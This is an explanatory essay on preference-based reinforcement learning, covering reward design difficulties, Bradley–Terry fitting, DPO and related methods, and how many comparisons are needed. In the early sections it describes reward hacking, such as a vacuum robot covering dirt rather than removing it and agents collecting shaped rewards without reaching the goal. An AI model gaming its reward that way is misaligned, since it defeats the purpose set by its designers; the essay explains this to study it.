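# Does Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Remove the Work of Specifying Rewards, or Move It?

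## Why rewards are hard to write, and what comparisons are meant to replace

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and in most applications a person has to write the rule that produces it. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces that rule with comparisons. A judge, usually a person, picks the better of two pieces of the agent's behaviour, and the agent learns from many such choices. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two research groups introduced the idea independently in 2011. A closely related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has since become familiar through its use in training large language models. Lambert's *Reinforcement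 Learning from Human Feedback* traces that method to tasks whose reward functions are hard to design.

It is less clear whether comparisons remove the difficulty of writing rewards or only move it, since the judge also needs some basis for choosing.

### Reward, return and value

At every step the agent is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and takes an action, such as applying torques to the motors. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions. A segment is a short continuous piece of a trajectory.

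A reward function $R$ gives a number $R(s,a)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$. The return of a trajectory $\tau$ with $H$ steps is the sum of those numbers along the way:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

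Value differs from reward, although people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards under a given policy. In chess, the reward is usually zero until the game is won or lost, but positions in the middle of the game differ enormously in value because some lead to wins. The designer writes only the reward, and the algorithm works out the values.

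### Why the numbers are hard to supply

Some tasks already have a natural measure to use as the reward. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, mention passengers' waiting time when a program controls lifts, and the distance a robot covers when it learns to walk. For other tasks the designer has to invent a numerical reward, and Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, attribute most of the difficulty to four problems.

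One reason rewards are hard to write is reward hacking, in which the agent earns the reward without doing the task. For example, suppose a robotic vacuum cleaner earns reward once all the dirt has gone. The robot detects dirt only through its camera, so it may cover the dirt up instead of removing it.

A reward function also has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it. A robot that earns reward only at the goal may wander for a long time before it earns any, so the designer adds smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Wirth and colleagues note how hard it is to balance this guidance against the goal itself. Shaping also makes reward hacking more likely. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that shaped rewards often go to behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself, and that agents have learned to collect these intermediate rewards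 without achieving the goal.

It is also hard to choose a reward for events that should never happen. Minus infinity, the natural choice, gives every policy with any risk of the event an expected return of minus infinity, so the algorithm treats a small risk the same as a large one. The designer has to pick a finite number instead, with no particular reason to prefer one to another. The remaining problem is how to trade off several measured quantities. If nobody knows the right weights, the designer has to guess some, train a policy, look at what it does and guess again.

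Cancer treatment has both of these last two problems. *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, 2009) used reinforcement learning to find chemotherapy doses from the records of 1,000 simulated patients. Two numbers, tumour size and treatment toxicity, described each patient, who received a monthly dose between 0 and 1 for six months. The reward was −60 for a death, +15 for a cure, and +5, 0 or −5 for smaller changes.

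Ignoring the small terms, those numbers determine how many extra cures offset an extra death. A treatment that kills one more patient in a hundred loses 0.6 in expected reward, so it must cure four more to make up the loss. With a penalty of −120, it would have to cure eight more. This is a grave medical judgement, and it enters the program as a by-product of two round numbers. Fürnkranz and colleagues call the −60 rather arbitrary and count four thresholds and eight scores that had to be chosen for this reward function. They also report that the original team had noticed that these choices strongly influenced the results. In their own discussion, Zhao and colleagues say more cautiously that the effect of changing the numbers is unclear and deserves further study.

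In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), Regan and Boutilier call the idea that an agent can simply observe its reward a "convenient fiction", because someone has to specify that reward. They write that people find it extremely difficult to say precisely how strongly they prefer one thing to another. People also have to do this for every state and action, though the burden shrinks somewhat if the reward breaks down into a few attributes. And they may confuse reward with long-term value. For example, a chess player asked to put a number on a strong middle-game position will give a high one, because such positions win games. If the designer writes that number into the reward function, the agent earns it on top of the reward for winning, and will hold the position if that earns more reward than finishing the game. Regan and Boutilier add that rewards vary between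 users much more than the workings of the environment do, so someone has to specify them again for each user.

It might seem that these difficulties belong to soft subjects like wellness. A hydroelectric project in Quebec suggests otherwise, since every quantity in its reward function was a flow, a volume or an amount of power. Grinberg, Precup and Gendreau, in *Optimizing Energy Production Using Policy Search and Predictive State Representations*, set out to control a chain of four power stations run by the utility Hydro-Québec. Each week the policy had to set three turbine speeds, all of them continuous variables. The reward for a year was

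$$R = \sum_{w=1}^{52}\Big[P(w) - \sum_{i=1}^{3}\alpha_i C_i(w)\Big]$$

where $P(w)$ is the power produced in week $w$, $C_i(w)$ is a penalty for breaking the $i$-th of three rules and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. The rules protect fish. They require a minimum flow so that fish can pass, a nearly steady flow in weeks 43 to 45 when fish spawn, and a minimum volume in one reservoir, which keeps the outflow warmer and matters less than the other two.

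Writing the reward involves choosing the shape of each penalty as well as its weight. The penalty for unsteady flow grows with the square of the excess, so many small breaches can add up to a smaller penalty than a few large ones. One of the new policies broke the spawning rule in 28% of years, against 22% for the utility's own solution, but by a much smaller margin (2.6 on average against 11). Deciding which is better for the fish requires a biologist, but whoever chose the exponent had already made that decision. (The printed penalties also use a minimum where they should use a maximum, so as written they penalize the plant for keeping the rules. The reported results don't reflect this, so the error is probably only in the printed text, but it is an easy one to make.) Grinberg and colleagues add that practitioners often judge a solution by criteria that the formulation omits. One such criterion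 here was smoothness, because large swings in turbine speed are undesirable and hard to explain to an operator.

A later McGill University lecture, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning. Learning Decisions from Preferences*, describes the same work more bluntly. The researchers spent a lot of time trying to craft a reward function that captured the objective, and reward hacking was a major issue. They tried constrained and risk-sensitive methods, but found that tuning these was no better than fitting rewards. They ended up with a randomised search over policies, which still used the formula above to score each candidate.

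### Learning a reward from comparisons

Preference-based methods try to get the reward function from a judge's choices instead. In the most common version the training program repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores the trajectories.
2. The program picks pairs of segments and shows them to the judge, often as short video clips. The judge says which of the two is better.
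3. The program fits a reward function to all the answers so far. This is the learned reward.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the learned reward, and the agent goes back to acting.

The learned reward is meant to save the judge's time. A person could in principle score every action directly, but an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In a 2017 paper, a page of which McGill University reproduces, Christiano and colleagues call direct human reward on that scale prohibitively expensive. With a learned reward, the agent can practise for as long as needed on a modest number of human answers. It also matters that people keep making comparisons during training, because the policy changes and comparisons of its new behaviour help correct the learned reward where the agent has begun to exploit its flaws.

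To fit a reward to choices, the designer needs a response model, that is, an assumption about how the judge's answers depend on what the judge values. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. For two segments $A$ and $B$ with total rewards $R(A)$ and $R(B)$,

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(B) - R(A)\big)}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the judge prefers $A$. If the totals are equal, the formula gives 50%. If $A$ leads by 1, it gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. The fitting program adjusts the reward function until the answers that the judge really gave come out as probable as possible.

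The formula uses only the difference between the two segments' total rewards, and the judge's inconsistency sets the scale of that difference. With just these two segments, if the judge prefers $A$ in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting difference is about 1. If the judge always prefers $A$, a larger difference always fits better, without limit, so the fitted value depends on details of the fitting program, such as its limit on reward size and when it stops. A doctor who always prefers survival to death therefore supplies the order of the two outcomes, but those comparisons don't determine the −60.

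The model is itself the designer's assumption. In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying observe that most methods treat the link between rewards and answers as known, often in this form, and call that arguably restrictive given how complex human preferences are.

### Writing a preference function and answering from one

One objection is that a preference function should be no easier to write than a reward function. A preference function takes two options and returns the preferred one, or the probability that the judge prefers the first. Anyone who has a reward function already has a preference function, because they can compare any two trajectories by their returns. A preference function over all possible behaviours therefore contains at least as much information as the reward ordering behind it.

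In a toy world with 10 states, 4 actions, no chance events and episodes of 10 steps, the reward function is a table of 40 numbers. From one starting state there are $4^{10}$ possible trajectories, about a million, which form roughly 550 billion pairs. The 40 numbers determine how the trajectories in every pair compare. Anyone who tried to write out the preference function would soon look for a rule that scores each trajectory instead of listing the pairs, and would then be designing a reward again.

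Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) formalize this in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*. They consider preferences between probability distributions over trajectories, because choosing a policy in an uncertain environment means choosing such a distribution. They use a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern to show exactly when a reward function, which may depend on the whole history so far, can express these preferences. The preferences must rank every pair, without cycles. Mixing both options with the same chance of some third outcome must never change which is better, or create a tie where there was none. Whenever $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ must be exactly as good as $B$. Under these conditions, the preferences determine the return of every trajectory, up to the choice of zero point and unit.

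A ranking of outcomes that are sure to happen puts death last, whether it is given −60 or some other number. The number matters when the options are gambles, such as one more death in a hundred against five more cures. A complete preference function has to cover choices between gambles too, and those are the choices that made the reward hard to write.

Some preferences meet only some of the theorem's conditions, and no reward function can represent them. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of a tie-breaking rule, where a second criterion counts only when two options are exactly equal on the first. The lecture from McGill University illustrates this with the power plant, where the first priority is to avoid flooding and the water in the second reservoir matters only to break ties. Another example is an outcome so bad that any plan that risks it ranks below every safe plan, and the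 risky plans are ranked only by how likely they make it. This is close to what people mean when they say something must be avoided no matter what, and it suggests why designers struggle to find the right finite penalty for such an event, since no such penalty exists for a preference of this kind. These preferences are still usable, because Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists in both examples. But they strengthen the objection, because preference functions can express everything that reward functions can and more, so specifying one in full cannot in general be less work than specifying a reward function.

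The objection assumes a complete preference function, and Fürnkranz and colleagues avoided it in the cancer task by writing an incomplete one. In their rule, a trajectory in which the patient survives beats one in which the patient dies. Two deaths are incomparable. If the patient survives in both, one trajectory beats the other only when it is at least as good on peak toxicity and on final tumour size. The rule contains no −60 and no weights. Their policy chose among four dose levels, and on 200 new simulated patients it had a lower death rate than random dosing or any of the four doses held constant. The rule does reduce the work of specification, but partly because it omits the hardest comparison, between a smaller tumour with more toxicity and a larger tumour with less. The trained policy still strikes some balance between the two that nobody chose.

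The more general reply to the objection is that a person can use a preference function without writing it down. Fürnkranz and colleagues point to chess annotators, who fluently mark moves as good, dubious or a blunder and positions as slightly or decisively better for one side, though these marks don't translate into a definite chance of winning. Likewise, a corner in football is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is hard to say by how much. Christiano and colleagues aimed their method at tasks in which people can recognise the behaviour they want but may not be able to demonstrate it, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. On this view, the judge never needs to write down the 550 billion comparisons and makes only the few that the training program requires.

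This reply seems right as far as it goes, and it is the reason the method works. The method replaces a complete specification with a sample of comparisons. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) note in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that preferences arguably contain less information than rewards, and a plain choice between two clips yields at most one bit. The learned reward has to rank every pair the judge never saw, using the response model and whatever else the designer built into it. So the reply holds only if a person can give enough answers to determine acceptable behaviour, and only if the designer's choices before the first question are easier to get right than the reward would have been.

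## Choosing what to compare and what to learn from it

Before anyone answers a query, the designer has to decide which two options it will compare and what the program should learn from the answers. Both decisions get harder as the number of available actions grows, and a robot arm with continuous joint torques has infinitely many actions in every state.

### Actions, states or trajectories

An action preference compares two actions in the same state, a state preference compares two states, and a trajectory preference compares two trajectories or segments. Wirth and colleagues point out that trajectory preferences formally include the other two, since a trajectory can be a single step long. But the three comparisons are quite different tasks for the judge.

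The judgement of an action can differ from the judgement of the state it leads to, as chess annotations show. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that an excellent move may only save a player from immediate defeat, so it need not lead to a good position. A move that overlooks a checkmate is bad even if the position after it is still good.

With action preferences, the judge has to know whether "better" means better immediately or in the long run. Comparisons of immediate benefit are hard to use because each applies to only one state and provides no way to weigh a gain there against a loss in another. Comparisons of long-run benefit are easy to use, since the program only has to take the preferred action in every state. But to make them, the judge has to predict where each action leads if the agent behaves well afterwards, and may never have seen it behave well. A chess master can do this for moves,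 but hardly anyone could do it for two torques at a robot's elbow that last a fiftieth of a second.

A judge who compares states doesn't have to compare actions, but must still predict what will happen from each state. The program also needs a model of which actions lead to which states before it can turn the judge's preferences into a policy.

Trajectory preferences require no forecast, because the judge sees the outcome. The program instead has the difficult task of working out which of the many steps led to the preference, known as the temporal credit assignment problem. If a robot spills water at the end of a clip, the mistake may have been how it gripped the jug three seconds earlier. If the two trajectories start from different states, the judge may prefer one for its lucky start rather than for better behaviour. Wirth and colleagues still consider trajectories the least demanding option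 for the judge, and Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, report that they have become the most common one.

### Learning which action is better

Fürnkranz and colleagues found a way to get long-run action preferences without asking anyone to foresee anything. Their algorithm, preference-based policy iteration, simulates the consequences of each action and compares the resulting trajectories. It learns an action preference function as follows:

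1. The program samples a set of states.
2. In each of them it tries every available action in a simulator and then follows the current policy to the end. It repeats this several times per action. Each such run is called a roll-out.
3. It compares roll-outs that began with different actions. If one action wins significantly more often than another, the program records that preference for that state.
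4. For every pair of actions, it trains a classifier that takes a state and predicts which of the two actions is better there.
5. The new policy works by voting. Each classifier votes for one of its two actions, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. The program then returns to step 1 with this policy.

The simulator has to be able to start from any sampled state, which a real robot usually can't do.

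The team first tested preference-based policy iteration on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. Both have a known reward, so a program supplied the comparisons. The older method used for comparison trains one classifier to predict the best action, and discards any state where no action is significantly better than all the others. It discards more data as the actions become finer, because neighbouring forces have nearly the same effect. With 3 actions in the pole task, the older method could use 59% of the sampled states and preference-based policy iteration could use 74%. With 9 actions, the figures were 27% and 78%. In the car task with 9 actions, they were 15% and 54%.

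The new algorithm's maximum success rate also stayed roughly the same as the number of actions rose to 17, while the older method's fell. A third variant used the pairwise classifiers but trained them only on comparisons involving the best action, and its success rate fell too. So the benefit seems to come from comparisons between mediocre actions, which the other two methods discard, and not from the voting.

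Their other test was the cancer task, with the incomplete preference rule in place of the −60. The program simulated 1,000 patients for training and ran ten pairs of simulated treatments for each pair of doses. Besides the lower death rate, the learned policy had a combination of peak toxicity and final tumour size that no random mixture of the four constant doses could beat on both measures. However, the method needed only six classifiers because Fürnkranz and colleagues had replaced a continuous dose with four levels.

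### When there are too many actions to list

Each pair of actions needs its own classifier, so $k$ actions need $k(k-1)/2$ classifiers, which is 45 for 10 actions and 136 for 17. A seven-jointed arm with ten torque settings per joint has $10^7$ actions and about $5 \times 10^{13}$ pairs. Even at one byte per classifier, storing them would take 50 terabytes. Ten settings per joint is coarse, and twenty would give about $8 \times 10^{17}$ pairs. Simulation also becomes impossible, since ten roll-outs per action would mean 100 million trajectories for every sampled state.

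Fürnkranz and colleagues identify storing the classifiers as the main obstacle. Training time depends on how many comparisons the program has observed, and a faster voting procedure finds the winner using only about $k \log k$ classifiers. They also tried comparing just two random actions per state, which worked about as well for a given number of comparisons but used more simulated steps. None of this reduces the number of classifiers, and they advise against the method for very large action spaces. Wirth and colleagues' survey found two methods that learn an action preference function, and it lists a discrete action space as a requirement for both.

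A single neural network can solve the storage problem because nobody has to list the pairs of actions. It takes the state and both actions as inputs and returns the probability that the first action is better. For the seven-joint arm, the inputs are 14 torques and a description of the state. What the network learns about one torque carries over to similar ones.

The agent still has to find a good action. If it draws 100 candidates and compares every pair, it needs 4,950 comparisons per decision, or almost 250,000 a second for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second. And 100 candidates are very few in seven dimensions, since trying every combination of just two settings per joint takes 128. A knockout tournament would need only 99 comparisons, but it reliably finds the best candidate only if the preferences contain no cycles.

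A function that gives each action a numerical value also requires a search over actions. The usual solution is to train a policy network to propose high-scoring actions, and a similar approach is possible with a preference function. But a preference function gives only the probability that an action is preferred to another, so the designer has to choose which action to compare against.

Another problem, regardless of the number of actions, is that which action is better in the long run depends on what the agent does next. Leaving a motorway early may be better for a driver who gets lost at the big interchange but worse for one who doesn't. Old action comparisons can therefore become wrong as the policy improves, and Fürnkranz and colleagues retrained their classifiers from scratch in every round.

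### When no action is best

Preferences can also run in a circle. Imagine a robot that can hand someone a cup in three ways, and a judge who cares about speed, smoothness and distance from the person's face. The ways rank as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | C | B |
| Smoothness | B | A | C |
| Distance | C | B | A |

If the judge prefers whichever way is better on more criteria, A beats C, C beats B and B beats A. Each choice is sensible, but no way of handing over the cup beats both of the others. The same cycle appears if three people vote in place of the three criteria, even though each person's ranking is consistent. In preference-based policy iteration, each action would get one vote, so the choice would depend on the tie-breaking rule.

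A learned reward hides the problem without solving it. When the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to this judge's answers, it gives all three ways the same total reward, so it predicts an even split for every pair, even though the judge is always sure which is better.

Game theory has a substitute for the best action, called the von Neumann winner. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define it as a policy whose expected win rate against any other policy is at least 50%. The reason to expect one comes from a game in which two players each pick an option and the judge decides who wins. The game treats both players alike, so neither can have an advantage, and with finitely many options the minimax theorem guarantees a strategy that at least breaks even on average against every opponent. That strategy may have to be random. In the example, it picks A, B and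 C with probability one third each. Against an opponent who always plays A, it wins a third of the time, loses a third and ties a third. A tie counts as half a win, so its expected win rate is 50%.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) applied this idea to language models. It trains a preference function that takes a prompt and two responses, then searches for a policy that no other policy beats on average. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy et al., 2024) introduced a simpler procedure, self-play preference optimisation, and tested it on continuous control. Since both players face the same game, one policy can play against itself. The program draws several trajectories from the current policy and compares them. The share of comparisons a trajectory wins becomes its reward, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm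 then maximises. The opponent is always the current policy, so it doesn't have to be chosen separately.

The drawback is that the judge has to compare trajectories in every new batch, because the opponent keeps changing. Comparing every pair in a batch of ten takes 45 answers, so a trained preference function or a program has to stand in for the person. Someone with circular preferences also may not want a robot that hands over the cup in a different way each time. Nearly all the methods below assume that cycles are rare enough to ignore.

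### Learning a reward for outcomes

The more common choice is to learn a reward function from comparisons of trajectories. The learned reward scores what happened in a trajectory, so its size depends on how the designer describes states and actions, not on how many actions there are. Including the arm's torques adds only seven inputs, and a reward that scores states alone needs no inputs for actions.

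An early example without a model of the environment comes from Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features and $w$ the list of weights. Adding up the features along a trajectory $\tau$, with the usual discount, gives a list $\psi(\tau)$, and the return is $w \cdot \psi(\tau)$. If the judge prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$, the weights should satisfy

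$$w \cdot \big(\psi(\tau_1) - \psi(\tau_2)\big) > 0$$

Each answer therefore rules out about half of the possible directions for $w$. One version of the algorithm keeps every weight between −1 and 1 and looks for the weights that satisfy these inequalities by the largest total margin, counting violations double. A standard solver did this in under a tenth of a second.

The program estimates the long-run value of actions the agent has already tried, then fits a new policy that makes the better ones more likely, so the update never has to list every possible action. A limit on how far the policy can move in one update keeps the agent exploring.

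One of the tests was the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up. After 15 rounds and 16 comparisons, the median policy scored −211.3, where a score closer to zero means reaching the goal in fewer steps. An earlier method that learned action preferences scored −385.2 in the same setup. The difference is only indirect evidence for learning a reward instead of action preferences, because the two algorithms also differ in other ways. The comparisons came from a scripted teacher that counted steps, and the experimenters made sure that every run found a usable preference within its first three rounds. With 300 weights to fit from only 16 comparisons, the features and the fitting rule must have determined much of the reward.

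Later systems replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and trained the policy by policy-gradient methods. In their simplest form these adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability, or for continuous actions the probability density, that the policy gives to the action it took at time $t$. $G_t$ is the total learned reward from then on. Actions followed by high reward become more likely. For the seven-joint arm, the policy network can output an average torque and a spread for each joint, which makes 14 numbers. The agent draws its torques from those distributions, and the formula needs only the density of the torques it drew. Nobody has to compare them with the alternatives.

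According to Abdelkareem and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues were the first to represent the learned reward with a deep network, which they used to train their policies. A later approach saves time by reusing the agent's old experience, but it has to recalculate all the stored rewards whenever new answers change the learned reward.

Wirth and colleagues see another advantage in learning a reward. A reward doesn't depend on how the environment works, so it is often simpler than a long-run value and easier to carry over to a new setting. If someone fits the arm with a heavier gripper, a reward for placing cups gently still applies, but judgements about which torque is better probably don't. The advantage is smaller in practice, because a learned reward may be badly wrong about behaviour unlike anything the judge has compared.

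### Training the policy directly

To avoid the extra step of learning a reward, some early methods learned a policy directly from preferences, but they had their own drawbacks. Wirth and colleagues describe a method from 2012 that treated a policy as more plausible the closer its trajectories were to the ones the judge preferred. The designer had to define "close", which is hard when states have many dimensions. In another method, the judge compared trajectories from pairs of candidate policies. This needed no measure of distance, but the comparisons gave no information about new policies, so the method needed a great many comparisons.

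Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, made the idea popular for language models in 2023. A prompt $x$ plays the part of the state and a complete response $y$ the part of the action. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of earning a high reward without moving too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage of training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

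KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the difference counts. For any reward $r$, the policy that solves this problem is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can calculate in practice. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

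$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, and both responses answer the same prompt, the $Z(x)$ terms cancel and the impossible sum disappears. Writing $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ and $\sigma(u)$ for $1/(1+e^{-u})$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_1) - \beta \log \rho(y_2)\big)$$

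Training adjusts $\pi$ to make the judge's actual answers as probable as possible. It uses no separate reward network and no trial and error, which makes it simpler and more stable, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). In the original experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, this approach matched or exceeded the standard method on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

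But the reward has only changed form. It is now the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this form can represent every reward the Bradley–Terry model can distinguish. The designer therefore makes the same assumptions about the judge as before, and still cannot represent circular preferences.

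The designer also still has to choose $\beta$, because the judge's answers don't determine it and different values produce very different behaviour. Suppose the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to $y_1$ having a reward higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the fitted policy raises the odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7, compared with the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

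### Extending direct training to continuous control

Two clips of a moving robot seldom begin in the same state, and this breaks the cancellation. To see how, let $V(s)$ be the best value the agent can achieve from state $s$, and suppose for simplicity that the environment has no randomness and there is no discounting. If the agent's goal includes a small bonus, with weight $\alpha$, for keeping its actions varied, the total reward of a segment that runs from $s_0$ to $s_k$ is

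$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} R(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \alpha \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_0) - V(s_k)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. In the language-model case, $V(s_0)$ corresponds to the $\beta \log Z(x)$ that cancels, and nothing follows the response. Here the values of the first and last states remain, and the program doesn't know them.

Contrastive preference learning removes them by changing the response model. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, assume that people judge how close each action came to the best available one, and not how much reward the segment collected. Imagine a robot that earns reward only at a goal, and two clips in which it fails to get there. Both have zero reward, but most people would prefer the clip in which it moves towards the goal. Under this assumption only the first sum on the right-hand side counts, and with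 a discount factor the model becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{A} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{B} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)$$

DPO is the special case in which both segments are one step long and start in the same state. Continuous actions are not a problem, because a policy that outputs a mean and spread for each torque directly gives the probability density of any torque value.

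Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as pressing a button and opening a drawer. With one comparison for every two segments, it outperformed a learned reward on five of the six tasks when the policy received the positions of objects as numbers. When the policy received camera images, the two were about equal. The direct method used fewer parameters (2.1 million against 9.6 million) and took less time to train (10.2 hours against 16.5).

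The direct method's advantage was larger when the program labelled every possible pair of segments, but 2,500 segments make about 3.1 million pairs, far more than any person could judge. For an experiment with only 100 or 500 human answers, the team first trained a model to predict the person's choice between two segments and used it to label many more pairs, which reintroduced a learned preference function. Results were mixed. The direct method scored 109 against 89 for a learned reward on one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, but 48 against 72 on one for a walking robot.

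Direct training has its own weakness when data are limited. The formula uses only the actions in the judged segments, so many policies fit the answers equally well, including some that strongly favour actions absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues give the rejected segment slightly less weight, which favours policies that stay close to the data, but the size of that adjustment is another number to choose. They also acknowledge that the method requires the judge's discount factor, which would be hard to explain to a person, let alone measure.

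Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, keep the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and the troublesome values. Their program learns a function $Q(s,a)$, the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and recovers the reward by subtracting the value of what comes next:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. For a fixed policy, every reward function corresponds to exactly one $Q$, so a program that learns $Q$ doesn't need a separate network for the reward. It puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits $Q$ to the judge's answers.

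Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the comparison of two equally long segments, but it raises all the long-run values, which can then grow without limit. Hejna and Sadigh prevent this with a penalty on large rewards. Removing the penalty cut the score on a hopping task from 74 to 10. With the penalty, their method did at least as well as a learned reward on six of eight datasets of human comparisons and used a fifth fewer parameters. Training was sometimes less stable, because the implied reward and the policy kept changing together.

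Researchers are still developing direct methods for robots. *RoDiF* (2026), for instance, shows how to use human preferences, without a learned reward, to adjust diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing random noise.

### Results with few comparisons

A recent comparison is less favourable to both methods. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) tested them on ten simulated arm tasks, with data from four policies that ranged from poor to good. The table gives the average success rate. Plain imitation copies all the behaviour in the data and ignores the preferences.

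| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 46% | 57% |
| Inverse preference learning | 46% | 60% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 43% | 68% |
| Learned score, then reinforcement learning (two versions) | 49–50% | 71–74% |
| PAWS (two versions) | 51–52% | 78% |

With 50 comparisons, contrastive and inverse preference learning did slightly worse than ignoring the preferences. For contrastive preference learning, a mismatch between the teacher and the method's assumptions can't explain this, because the scripted teacher ranked segments by how probable their actions were under an expert policy, which is very nearly what the method assumes. The settings may have contributed, since Taranovic and colleagues used those recommended by the method's inventors, who had tuned them on 10,000 comparisons.

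PAWS is a compromise between learning a score and training the policy directly. Like the usual methods, it uses comparisons of whole segments to fit a function that scores each action. But those comparisons determine only the total score for each segment, and countless ways of dividing that total among the steps fit equally well. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the individual scores anyway, while PAWS uses only the totals. It trains the policy to imitate the segments in the data, weighting each segment $\tau$ by $\exp(A(\tau)/\lambda)$, where $A(\tau)$ is its total score and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the best segments dominate.

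To check that this caused the improvement, the team kept the same scoring function but weighted each action by its own score. With 500 comparisons, average success fell from 78% to 63–67%, depending on the type of network.

They also collected answers from ten people, who each made 50 comparisons on two of the tasks. PAWS did best on both, and both versions of the learned score also beat contrastive preference learning. But on the door-opening task, one version reached 77% and the other only 64%, compared with 74% for plain imitation. A separate score evidently doesn't guarantee that a small number of human answers will help.

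PAWS avoids the credit assignment problem by giving every action in a segment the same credit. This suits the team's data, in which each segment came from a single policy and tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect it to work less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions. For example, a robot might grasp a cup perfectly and then put it down clumsily. If the judge prefers that clip to one in which the robot never picks up the cup, the policy will learn to copy the clumsy ending too.

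## How many questions are needed, and which ones to ask

The methods above did poorly with 50 comparisons and better with 500. Counting bits gives a rough estimate of how many answers a task should need.

### A lower limit from counting bits

Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, such as a robot's speed, its energy use and its distance from people. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so only the direction of the list of weights matters. The possible directions form the surface of a sphere in 20 dimensions, and that surface has 19 dimensions. If the designer wants to know the direction to within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), each of the 19 dimensions has roughly 1/0.05 = 20 distinguishable positions. That makes about $20^{19}$ directions, and singling out one of them takes

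$$19 \times \log_2 20 \approx 82 \text{ bits}$$

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so about 82 answers is the minimum. Mistakes raise it. The unpredictability of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, called its entropy, is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If 10% of answers are wrong at random, each answer carries only $1 - h(0.1) \approx 0.53$ bits, and the minimum becomes 82/0.53, or about 155 answers. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles this minimum. Halving the permitted error adds only 19 bits, or about 36 answers.

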